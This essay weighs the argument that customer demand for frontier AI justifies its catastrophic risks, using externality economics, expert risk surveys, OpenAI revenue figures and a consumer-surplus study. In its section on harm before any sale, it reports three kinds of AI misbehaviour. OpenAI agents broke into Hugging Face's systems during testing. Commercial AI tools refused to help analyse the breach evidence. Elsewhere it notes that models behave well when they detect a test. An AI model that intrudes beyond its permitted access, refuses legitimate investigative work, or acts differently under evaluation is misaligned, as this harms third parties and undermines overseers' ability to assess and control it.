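# Can market demand justify the catastrophic risks of frontier AI?

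## The argument from paying customers, and the terms it uses

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time and their successors. They sell these systems to households and businesses, and sales have grown very fast. Some of their leaders warn that the work could end in disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build superintelligence, quotes both men.

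Defenders of going ahead often point to the customers. The market justification is the claim that paying demand for AI products justifies the risks of developing them. It mostly turns up in pieces, as when OpenAI presents its revenue as a measure of the value it delivers. Put together, the pieces make this argument:

1. People and businesses pay for AI products.
2. Their payments show that the products have value to them.
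3. They pay a great deal, so the value is large.
4. A value that large outweighs the risk of developing frontier AI.
5. Developing frontier AI is therefore justified.

Nobody disputes that customers pay, but their payments show value only if they know what they are buying and are free to refuse it. Most of the argument's difficulties are in premise 4, which weighs gains to one group of people against a danger to a much larger group. It also treats payments for existing models as a reason to build new ones, although the dangers that worry Amodei and Altman come mostly from future models. A defender can reply that every existing model was once a future model too, and that customers bought it when it was released.

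The argument has four versions, and a reader may accept one while rejecting the others. The most modest treats revenue as evidence of value and leaves risk out, so even a fierce critic of the companies could agree with it. The second, the offset version, adds premise 4 and claims that the value makes up for the risk. The third treats revenue as a means to safety instead of weighing value against risk, since a company with customers can pay for safety research and influence how the industry behaves. Anthropic makes a case like this. The fourth treats purchase as a form of consent, so that buyers who have heard the warnings and buy anyway have accepted the risk. This version needs no estimate of value, but it covers only the buyers. OpenAI said in August that its products reach more than one billion people a week, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion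 as AI growth accelerates* (2026), which leaves some seven billion people who have not accepted the risk by using them.

### A factory, its customers and a town

A hypothetical factory can illustrate the economic terms. It makes 1,000 electric motors a year. Each motor costs $40 to make and sells for $60, so the factory takes in $60,000 and keeps $20,000 as profit. Its waste runs into a river, and 500 households live downstream.

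Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get something. Suppose each customer would have paid up to $110 for a motor. The $50 between that and the $60 price is consumer surplus, the value to buyers beyond what they pay. Over 1,000 motors, it comes to $50,000. With the factory's $20,000 profit, the people who take part in the trade gain $70,000 a year. Revenue is a poor measure of this gain. If a rival forced the price down to $45 and the same customers bought the same motors, revenue would fall to $45,000 but the gain would still be $70,000.

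The town's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. Its size depends on how one measures it. Each household would pay at most $80 a year to have clean water, so the town's willingness to pay (WTP) is $40,000 a year. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for losing something or bearing a harm. Each household would want $200 a year, which makes the town's WTA $100,000. WTA can be higher because income limits what a household can pay but not what it may ask. For the gravest losses, no sum may be enough, since few people would name a price for their own death. The factory does more good than harm if the town's loss is measured by WTP, but more harm than good if it is measured by WTA. Choosing between the two measures means deciding whether the town has a right to clean water, and the factory's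 sales have no bearing on that.

Catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a society or more, differs from steady pollution because in most years nothing happens. Suppose the factory keeps its waste behind a dam, with a 1 in 100 chance each year of a breach that does $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, again more than the trade is worth. In a typical year, though, the town loses nothing and the customers are content, so even many years of strong sales would be no evidence that the dam is safe.

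Externalities can also be benefits, which is the defender's best reply to anyone who says revenue overstates AI's value. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that makes further inventions possible. A customer who buys a factory's motor might use it to build a better refrigerator, and the people who then eat safer food never dealt with the factory. If AI is this kind of technology, its revenue leaves out much of the benefit as well as the harm, and either omission could be far larger than the revenue.

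Two economists gave the classic accounts of external costs. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), argued for taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Such a tax internalises the cost, meaning that whoever causes the harm bears it. If a filter costing $15,000 a year would clean the factory's waste, an owner facing a tax of $40,000 or $100,000 would buy it. Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the harm runs both ways, since protecting the town hurts the factory, and that the parties might manage without a tax. If the law is clear about who has the right to the river, and bargaining costs nothing, they will find the cheapest remedy themselves. The water ends up clean whoever holds the right, and the law determines only who pays. If the town holds it, the factory buys the filter because paying off the households would cost more. If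 the factory holds it, the households buy the filter together for $30 each.

Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, and he thought regulation was more likely to help when a harm, such as smoke, affects many people. No company could negotiate with the billions of people at risk from frontier AI. If the public had to pay developers to be careful, each person would do better to let the others pay. If developers had to buy the public's permission, any one person could refuse or demand a huge sum. Future generations cannot take part, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Pigou's tax avoids the negotiation, but the government must know the size of the harm to set the rate.

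### AI as a case of market failure

Economists call it a market failure when prices leave out costs of this kind, so that companies do too much of something harmful or too little to prevent it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term to AI in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They write that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is sexual imagery made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The harm to the victim is not counted in the cost of developing the product. Competition makes this worse, because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. It is also unclear whether the courts could correct the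 incentive, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. According to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's share prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

A respectable counterargument is that unsafe products drive customers away, so a company that wants to keep its revenue has a reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report* (first edition, 2025) said that damage to trust and reputation might give companies a stronger incentive for safety than short-term competition suggests. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, so the worry about underinvestment rested on theory and evidence from other industries. But reputation works best on harms that customers notice and care about. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives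 the example of a self-driving car, whose maker has a commercial reason to protect a passenger who might buy another car and a weaker reason to protect a pedestrian. The incentive can be too weak even within the market. In Tsoy's mathematical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a company that supplies a language model to other firms may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full benefit to those firms and their customers.

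### What customers pay

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four and adding OpenAI's figure gives a combined total of nearly $120 billion a year.

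That sum is rough. OpenAI's figure adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, and the two companies calculate their figures differently. In October, OpenAI's annualised revenue was revealed to be some $20 billion lower than investors had believed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Demand for one model also doesn't guarantee demand for the next. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. This matters for premise 4, which depends on customers wanting the successors.

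Customers' payments also do not yet cover the companies' costs. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting charge made up $94 billion of the loss, leaving a shortfall of about $10 billion. The products may well be worth more than they cost, but because revenue falls short, anyone who says so now has to rely on consumer surplus or wider benefits.

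### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the other side of the comparison, the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, the expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

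The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practice continues. With precautions five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. These are the average estimates for the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

| Risk | Current practice | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
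| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial loss, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is less than OpenAI and Anthropic now take in per year. US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, which puts a million deaths at about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Because the definition includes outcomes far short of extinction, the percentages are not estimates of extinction. They also should not be added up, because the experts never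 judged the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

The panel's estimates probably skew high, because some members volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) allows a rough check against a different panel, made up of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). They saw no more than a one-in-four chance that, by 2031, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone almost the same chance of causing an outcome with a death threshold 20,000 times higher, although their definition also included political and social harm.

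The Delphi panel was less divided on who would suffer. It rated users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and it assigned the most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. As with a factory and the town downstream of it, the risk falls largely on people other than the producer, but here many of those people are also customers.

Estimates of existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future, are further apart still. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated the chance of a less extreme event this century,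 an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Their median was 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some people inside the industry give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

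Prominent people reject such figures. Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not at all worried about AI wiping out humanity, and he blames recent incidents on poor design and oversight. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, are deeply concerned. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models has plainly been more intelligent than the last and that one will eventually surpass people. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen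 considers the whole case unfalsifiable. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 but insists that many other risks are real. Past accuracy does not settle who is right, because superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

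These doubts support the market justification less than one might expect. If LeCun is right, there is no extinction risk for revenue to offset, so the argument is unnecessary on that point. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) instead calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable. If so, nobody can say that the value of the products outweighs it. The people who need premise 4 are those who, like Amodei, think the danger is real, quantify it and keep building frontier AI.

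## OpenAI's claim that its revenue measures the value it delivers

In a January blog post, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar (2026) gave the company's version of premises 2 and 3, that payments show value and that large payments show a lot of it. She wrote that OpenAI follows a simple principle: "our business model should scale with the value intelligence delivers." The company sells subscriptions to individuals and teams, charges software developers by usage, and sells advertising aimed at people who are about to make a decision. Customers who get more out of the models should pay more, so revenue should rise with value.

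Friar compared three years of revenue with three years of compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs the models. Companies measure compute by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts (GW). The last column below shows the ratio of Friar's two figures.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Compute | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW | $10 billion |
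| 2025 | over $20 billion | about 1.9 GW | about $11 billion |

Friar explains the growth as a cycle. Compute makes better models possible, better models lead to better products, and better products bring in more users and more revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. She believes OpenAI would have grown even faster with more compute.

The figures fit the cycle better than the principle. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, so a gigawatt of compute presumably did more for customers in 2025 than in 2023, yet it brought in about the same revenue. That is what one would expect from a company that sells all the compute it can get at a fairly steady price. Customers may still have gained, but that gain would be consumer surplus, which revenue does not measure. Economists at Stanford have tried to estimate it for chatbots.

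Growth has slowed since then. Annualised revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $25 billion in February, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. Hindustan Times reported that it was close to $50 billion by the end of September and had barely moved by the end of November, which left it nearly 20% below OpenAI's forecast for the quarter. To triple again in 2026, it would have to reach about $64 billion by the end of December.

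Revenue also covers only part of OpenAI's next round of spending. The company has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, fifteen times its current annualised revenue, and it loses money. Investors have to cover the gap, and according to Hürriyet Daily News, they treat annualised revenue as the clearest signal of demand for AI. Current sales therefore bring in cash and also persuade investors that future customers will pay.

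### What OpenAI's leaders say about risk

Friar was writing for people who doubted the business, as the title of Techzine's *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company* suggests. She does not mention safety or catastrophe, and it would be unfair to treat her post as an argument that revenue outweighs the danger. Her colleagues' statements are the place to look for that argument.

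In an October interview, Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it, according to Business Standard's *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. He meant hacks, scams and other misuse, and he expected people to do far more good than harm. This is premise 4 applied to ordinary harms, and many people would accept the same trade-off for cars or the internet.

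Altman does not apply it to catastrophes. In the same interview he called catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, unacceptable, according to UNIAN's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*. A month earlier he had also called a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable. He said he did not know how anyone could arrive at such a number, but that the profit motive must not get in the way whether it was 10, 8 or 6, as HotNews.ro's *Ce a răspuns șeful OpenAI, întrebat dacă există o șansă de 10%* (2026) reports. He also says OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can monitor and control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In November the company went further and said it would rather never build superintelligence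 than give up human control of the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

In principle, then, OpenAI's leaders reject the offset version of the market justification for catastrophic risks. By Altman's standard, no amount of revenue would make a 6% risk of extinction acceptable. He has not said what percentage would be low enough. He says the industry can avoid taking any of these risks, and if it can, there is nothing to offset.

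Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, OpenAI is running a risk that its chief executive calls unacceptable, and it needs some justification for continuing other than its own stated standard. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers faster science, new treatments and stronger national security as reasons to keep building. Revenue is weak evidence that AI will deliver these benefits.

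### What the revenue does show

Much of Friar's inference is sound, because repeat purchases by informed buyers are good evidence of private benefit, meaning benefit to the buyer. Subscribers can cancel, and a software firm that renews its contract after six months of using a coding agent and fixing its mistakes knows better than any outside economist what the agent is worth to it. More than two million businesses were using OpenAI's products in August, twice as many as a year before, as Financial Express reported, and demand for coding software was driving much of the growth. Some of these businesses are surely experimenting or copying their rivals, but it is hard to believe that most of them keep paying for something useless.

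Some kinds of revenue are weaker evidence of value. Advertising in ChatGPT brings in about $3 billion a year, which measures what users' attention is worth to advertisers. That may be quite different from what the advertisements are worth to users. Friar also writes that developers' spending grows in direct proportion to the outcomes they get. But developers pay for the computing a model uses, so an agent that works for an hour and fails can cost as much as one that succeeds. Friar lists pricing by outcome among the arrangements that may come later, which suggests that developers' spending doesn't yet directly track outcomes.

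Revenue also depends on accounting methods that don't affect the value customers receive. A person who spoke to CNBC said investors had overestimated OpenAI's revenue by some $20 billion because the earlier figure counted gross revenue from its partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia.

Better data could fix most of these problems. OpenAI could report advertising revenue separately, and researchers could ask businesses what the agents saved them. But such data would not measure how dangerous the next model is.

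### The product bought and the programme funded

ChatGPT subscribers pay to use an existing model, and by Friar's account their money then helps pay for compute to train a different one. They can judge the model they have used, but they can't have taken account of risks in the new model that its developer hasn't discovered. The new model may not exist yet, and even its developers may not know what it will be able to do. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic has told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which may go unnoticed until after release.

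Companies commonly use revenue from current products to develop new ones. People who buy a car help pay for the design of the next model without being asked to approve it, but nobody cites this year's sales as evidence that next year's brakes will work. The mismatch between what customers buy and what their money funds is harmless until someone uses demand for the old product to defend the risks of the new one.

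A better objection is that customers do want the successor models. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and many businesses choose a supplier partly because they expect its models to keep improving. So past demand is reasonable evidence that the next model will be useful to somebody.

But Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the capabilities that make models more useful also bring risks. If so, strong demand for a new model doesn't show that the model is safe, because the same improvement can raise both demand and risk. Friar also says that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals", so sales help determine how fast the company expands. Although these signals are informative about what customers want, they provide almost no information about the danger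 to everyone else.

### Harm before any sale

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during testing. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Customers could not buy this model, but if the cycle works as Friar describes, their payments helped fund it.

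Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which has about 200 employees. The agents obtained some of its private data, and it had to investigate and contain the breach. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used an open model on its own machines to review more than 17,000 actions. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power, rather than cash, for outside researchers to use in building better defences.

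Delangue did not sue either, saying that his company had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). He described the talks with OpenAI as good, but neither the reports of them nor OpenAI's account in late August mentions any payment to Hugging Face. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in tools, training and technical help for cyber defence, to go first to operators of essential services in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Later that month a lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called it meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

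OpenAI also had losses. It paused some training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold, and it describes the cost and delay as significant. A company that expects losses like these has a reason to be careful, so the incentives are not as bad as they would be if all the losses had fallen on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's losses depended on how much of its own work it had to stop and repair. They would have been much the same if the damage to Hugging Face had been ten times greater, unless a court or a regulator had stepped in.

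Customers had little reason to react because the incident did not affect their data or interrupt the products they used. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, and its annualised revenue rose from just over $40 billion in August to nearly $50 billion at the end of September. The launch of GPT-6 may have hidden some loss of trust, but the breach was not visible in the revenue figures.

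The breach was far from a catastrophe, though in September Altman called it the most severe event OpenAI had seen. Some security researchers attribute it to human error in setting up the tests, which would make it easier to prevent next time. Whatever the cause, the harm came from developing a model, before anyone could decide whether to buy it. OpenAI's current safety policy covers risks that arise before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

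### Does releasing products step by step reveal problems early?

OpenAI's best reply is that selling products is part of how it learns to make them safe. Friar's post opens with this idea, saying that the company launched ChatGPT as a research preview to see what would happen when people used it. On this view, failures are fairly small while models are fairly weak. Millions of users will find faults that no laboratory test would, and the developer can correct them before it builds a stronger model. Governments and the public also get time to adjust. Customers' use of one model therefore does reveal something about the next, which is developed from it.

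Keeping models secret until they are finished would also be dangerous, because the world would face very powerful AI all at once and the company would hold a great deal of power in the meantime. Altman understands why some people would rather leave the technology to a single careful lab, but he finds that tradeoff unacceptable.

Evidence suggests that OpenAI has learned from its releases. After the July breach, it tested how often a model would try to break into computer infrastructure, with and without the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT. These protections could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had developed them for its customer products but had not applied them in the tests that went wrong, so its customers were probably using a much safer system than its researchers were.

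But a gradual release protects people only from the model being released. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). That is about as cautious as a commercial launch can be. Vetting customers still could not have prevented the breach a month later, because it was driven mainly by a model that was not on sale, with some help from GPT-5.6 agents running under reduced safeguards.

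Early discovery also helps little unless somebody acts on it. One team at OpenAI had noticed related misbehaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. They had the warning but needed more time, or better procedures, to use it. Friar's cycle leaves less time, since each successful release helps to pay for a larger model sooner. OpenAI seems to have recognised this conflict. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

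Step-by-step release works best for failures that first appear in a mild form and leave people able to respond, as scams and bad medical advice probably do. It is less suited to a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Anthropic has warned investors that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety. Even a small chance of disaster at each release adds up over many releases, as the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström illustrates with a story about a taxi driver.

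The case for gradual release is still serious, and it may well be right for most of the harms that Altman is willing to accept. But it depends on people using the models, whether or not they pay. A free preview with the same users would have taught OpenAI as much about the model's faults as a paid one.

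## The Stanford estimate of what chatbots are worth to their users

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so subscription revenue doesn't include what they gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, five economists, three of them at Stanford University, estimate that American users were receiving a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year from tools such as ChatGPT in early 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). This estimate is a better starting point than revenue for defending premise 3, that the value of AI products is large.

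### From a yes-or-no question to $172 billion

In March 2026 the economists surveyed 2,000 American adults through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and kept 1,908 of the responses. All the respondents had used generative AI at least once or twice. The economists asked each respondent whether they would give up access to all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

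Someone who accepts $50 to give up AI for a month values that month at no more than $50, and someone who refuses values it at more. A single answer reveals little about one person, but the roughly 270 answers for each sum show how many users would keep the tools rather than take the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured willingness to accept (WTA) because the respondents already had the tools. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that people who give up a product no longer have to buy it, so the compensation they ask for is what the product is worth to them beyond its price.

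To turn the answers into a demand curve, the economists fitted a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices. In this case it amounts to:

share of users who keep the tools = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b)

Here p is the sum on offer and m is the median WTA, the sum at which half of users would keep the tools. The exponent b controls how quickly users give in as the offer rises. The published median is $11.48, and the published mean then implies that b is about 0.41. That gives the following curve:

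| Offer for one month without AI | Users who would refuse it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $500 | 17–18% |

Mean WTA is the area under this curve between $0 and $500. It comes to $124.50 a month. The economists then needed the number of users. Another survey had found that 56% of adults used generative AI, which makes 115.33 million people between the ages of 18 and 64. The total for a year is:

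$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98.78 million users, gives $116.2 billion. Higher valuations alone would account for about $31 billion of the increase, and more users alone for about $19 billion. The rest comes from the two combined.

A third wave in July 2026 put the surplus at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. All the growth since March came from new users, and Nguyen reports that the average valuation fell slightly. The new users may have been more casual, or the fall may have been noise. Either way, the surplus can keep growing without AI becoming more valuable to the average user.

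### Why the mean is eleven times the median

If every user valued the tools as much as the median user does, the total for March would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, but it is a poor measure of how much a typical user values the tools. According to the curve, more than a quarter of users would accept $1 to give up AI for a month, while a minority would turn down $500.

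That minority strongly affects the result. Even if the 17–18% at the top of the curve value AI at exactly $500 a month, they contribute about $87 of the $124.50. In the survey, only 12% refused $500, and they would contribute $60 on the same assumption. The curve therefore seems to overstate how many people place a very high value on AI. But the calculation ignores any value above $500, so the estimate could also be too low. Only a few dozen people refused the top offer, which is a small sample for a question involving tens of billions of dollars.

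Frequent use is the best predictor of a high valuation. With other characteristics held constant, the median valuation of regular users is about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Using AI at work adds about $9, and being male adds about the same. A paid subscription adds only about $3 once frequency of use is taken into account, and income also makes little difference.

The gains are spreading, though. The median value was $0.52 a month in a smaller survey in December 2024, $3.39 in July 2025 and $11.48 in March 2026. (The economists also give $2.27 for 2025 in their text, which would make the growth from 2025 to 2026 steeper.) A defender of the market justification can fairly say that the typical user now gets something worth having, but its value to that user is about $140 a year, and 44% of American adults were not using these tools. A catastrophe would affect those adults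 too, and it would affect people in other countries, whom the survey did not cover.

### Reasons for doubt

The offers were hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept if the money were real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this bias among their study's limitations. They argue that it probably affected both surveys, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level.

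Real transactions would be a better test. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then select one assistant at random and sell access at cost to anyone who bid at least that much. Bids don't affect the price, so participants do best by stating their true maximum. However, this method measures willingness to pay (WTP), which is often lower than WTA.

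The sample may also be unrepresentative. People who take surveys online probably use AI more than others do, and 56% of these respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. The economists found no systematic relationship between a college degree and valuation, but frequency of use matters a great deal. They took the number of users from an outside survey, which keeps them from counting too many users but does not correct the average valuation if their respondents use AI more heavily than most users do.

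Other errors could make the estimate too low. Giving up AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as giving it up for a month. Respondents may have forgotten about the AI inside search engines and customer service. The total also leaves out users over 64, and older respondents tended to value the tools more.

The survey question covered all AI tools at once, which matters more for the market justification than any of these errors. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in their valuations, and people who used several tools did not value AI more, possibly because one tool can easily replace another. So if one company closed, its customers would probably keep most of their surplus by switching. Users would lose even less from a pause in frontier development, at least at first, because they would keep today's models and miss only the improvements. The survey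 did not measure how much users would value those improvements.

Respondents also considered giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A fifth of them thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. Someone who fears what AI will do could still refuse $500 to go without a chatbot for a month, because doing so would not save their job. An experiment with TikTok and Instagram users found that surplus can turn negative when people consider a product disappearing for everyone.

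Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate is not a full welfare analysis. They leave out the companies' profits and all externalities, giving addiction, lost expertise and faster scientific discovery as examples. Catastrophic risk is another externality, so the $172 billion covers only one side of premise 4. A comparison of the two sides should use the same measure for both. If users' gains are valued at what they would demand to give up their chatbots, the public's risk should be valued at what people would demand to bear it. Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction risk is one attempt to work out how much danger a given gain could justify.

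### The comparison with revenue

The economists compare their estimate of $172 billion with revenue of $14.2 billion and conclude that users receive most of the benefit. They describe the $14.2 billion as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, excluding sales to businesses. But their source, the market research firm Gartner (2025), published that figure in July 2025 as a forecast of all spending on generative AI models that year, including spending by organisations.

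The number is also out of date. Gartner (2026) has since put spending at about $13.0 billion in 2025 and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. With the 2026 forecast, the surplus is six times revenue instead of twelve. Even that forecast looks either too low or very narrow in scope, because Anthropic's revenue alone exceeded it in the first nine months of the year. Much of the AI companies' revenue comes from businesses around the world, whereas the survey measured the gains of individual users in the United States.

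A fair comparison would set American users' surplus against what they pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson came closer to this in an earlier article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes. They estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024 and put the same four companies' American generative AI revenue at about $7 billion. But revenue has grown so fast since then that the ratio may be quite different today.

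Even if the ratio is wrong, defenders of AI are right on the narrow point that revenue understates its value. Three-quarters of the respondents had no paid subscription, and many of them would still want a substantial sum to give up AI. Subscription revenue includes none of their gains.

### Nordhaus on how little innovators keep

Markets may also undervalue AI because inventions benefit people who never deal with the inventor. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) gives the best-known estimate of how much of the value of their inventions inventors keep. Nordhaus defines Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, as what innovators earn beyond a normal return on their investment and risk.

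His model starts with a competitive industry. Suppose a motor costs $100 to make and sells for $100, and an inventor finds a way to make it for $80. If she keeps 7% of the saving, she charges $81.40. She earns $1.40 on each motor, and the buyer saves $18.60. As rivals copy her method or find a better one, her share shrinks by about 20% a year. After five years she keeps about 50 cents of the $20, and buyers get the rest.

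Nordhaus could not trace the savings from every invention, so he used figures for the US economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001 to estimate innovators' share of the gains. He compared profit margins with growth in multifactor productivity, which is the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. Margins rose only a little when productivity grew quickly, whereas they should have risen sharply if innovators kept most of the gains. Eight versions of the calculation gave an initial share of roughly 6 to 10%, and he settled on 7%.

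Nordhaus could not also estimate from the data how fast the share shrinks, so he assumed 20% a year, a rate consistent with how long companies keep renewing their patents. He then added up the gains over time, assuming that the economy grows 3% a year and discounting future profits at 10%. Innovators ended up with 2.2% of the total, and his other estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the analysis to major industries and again found that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the gains.

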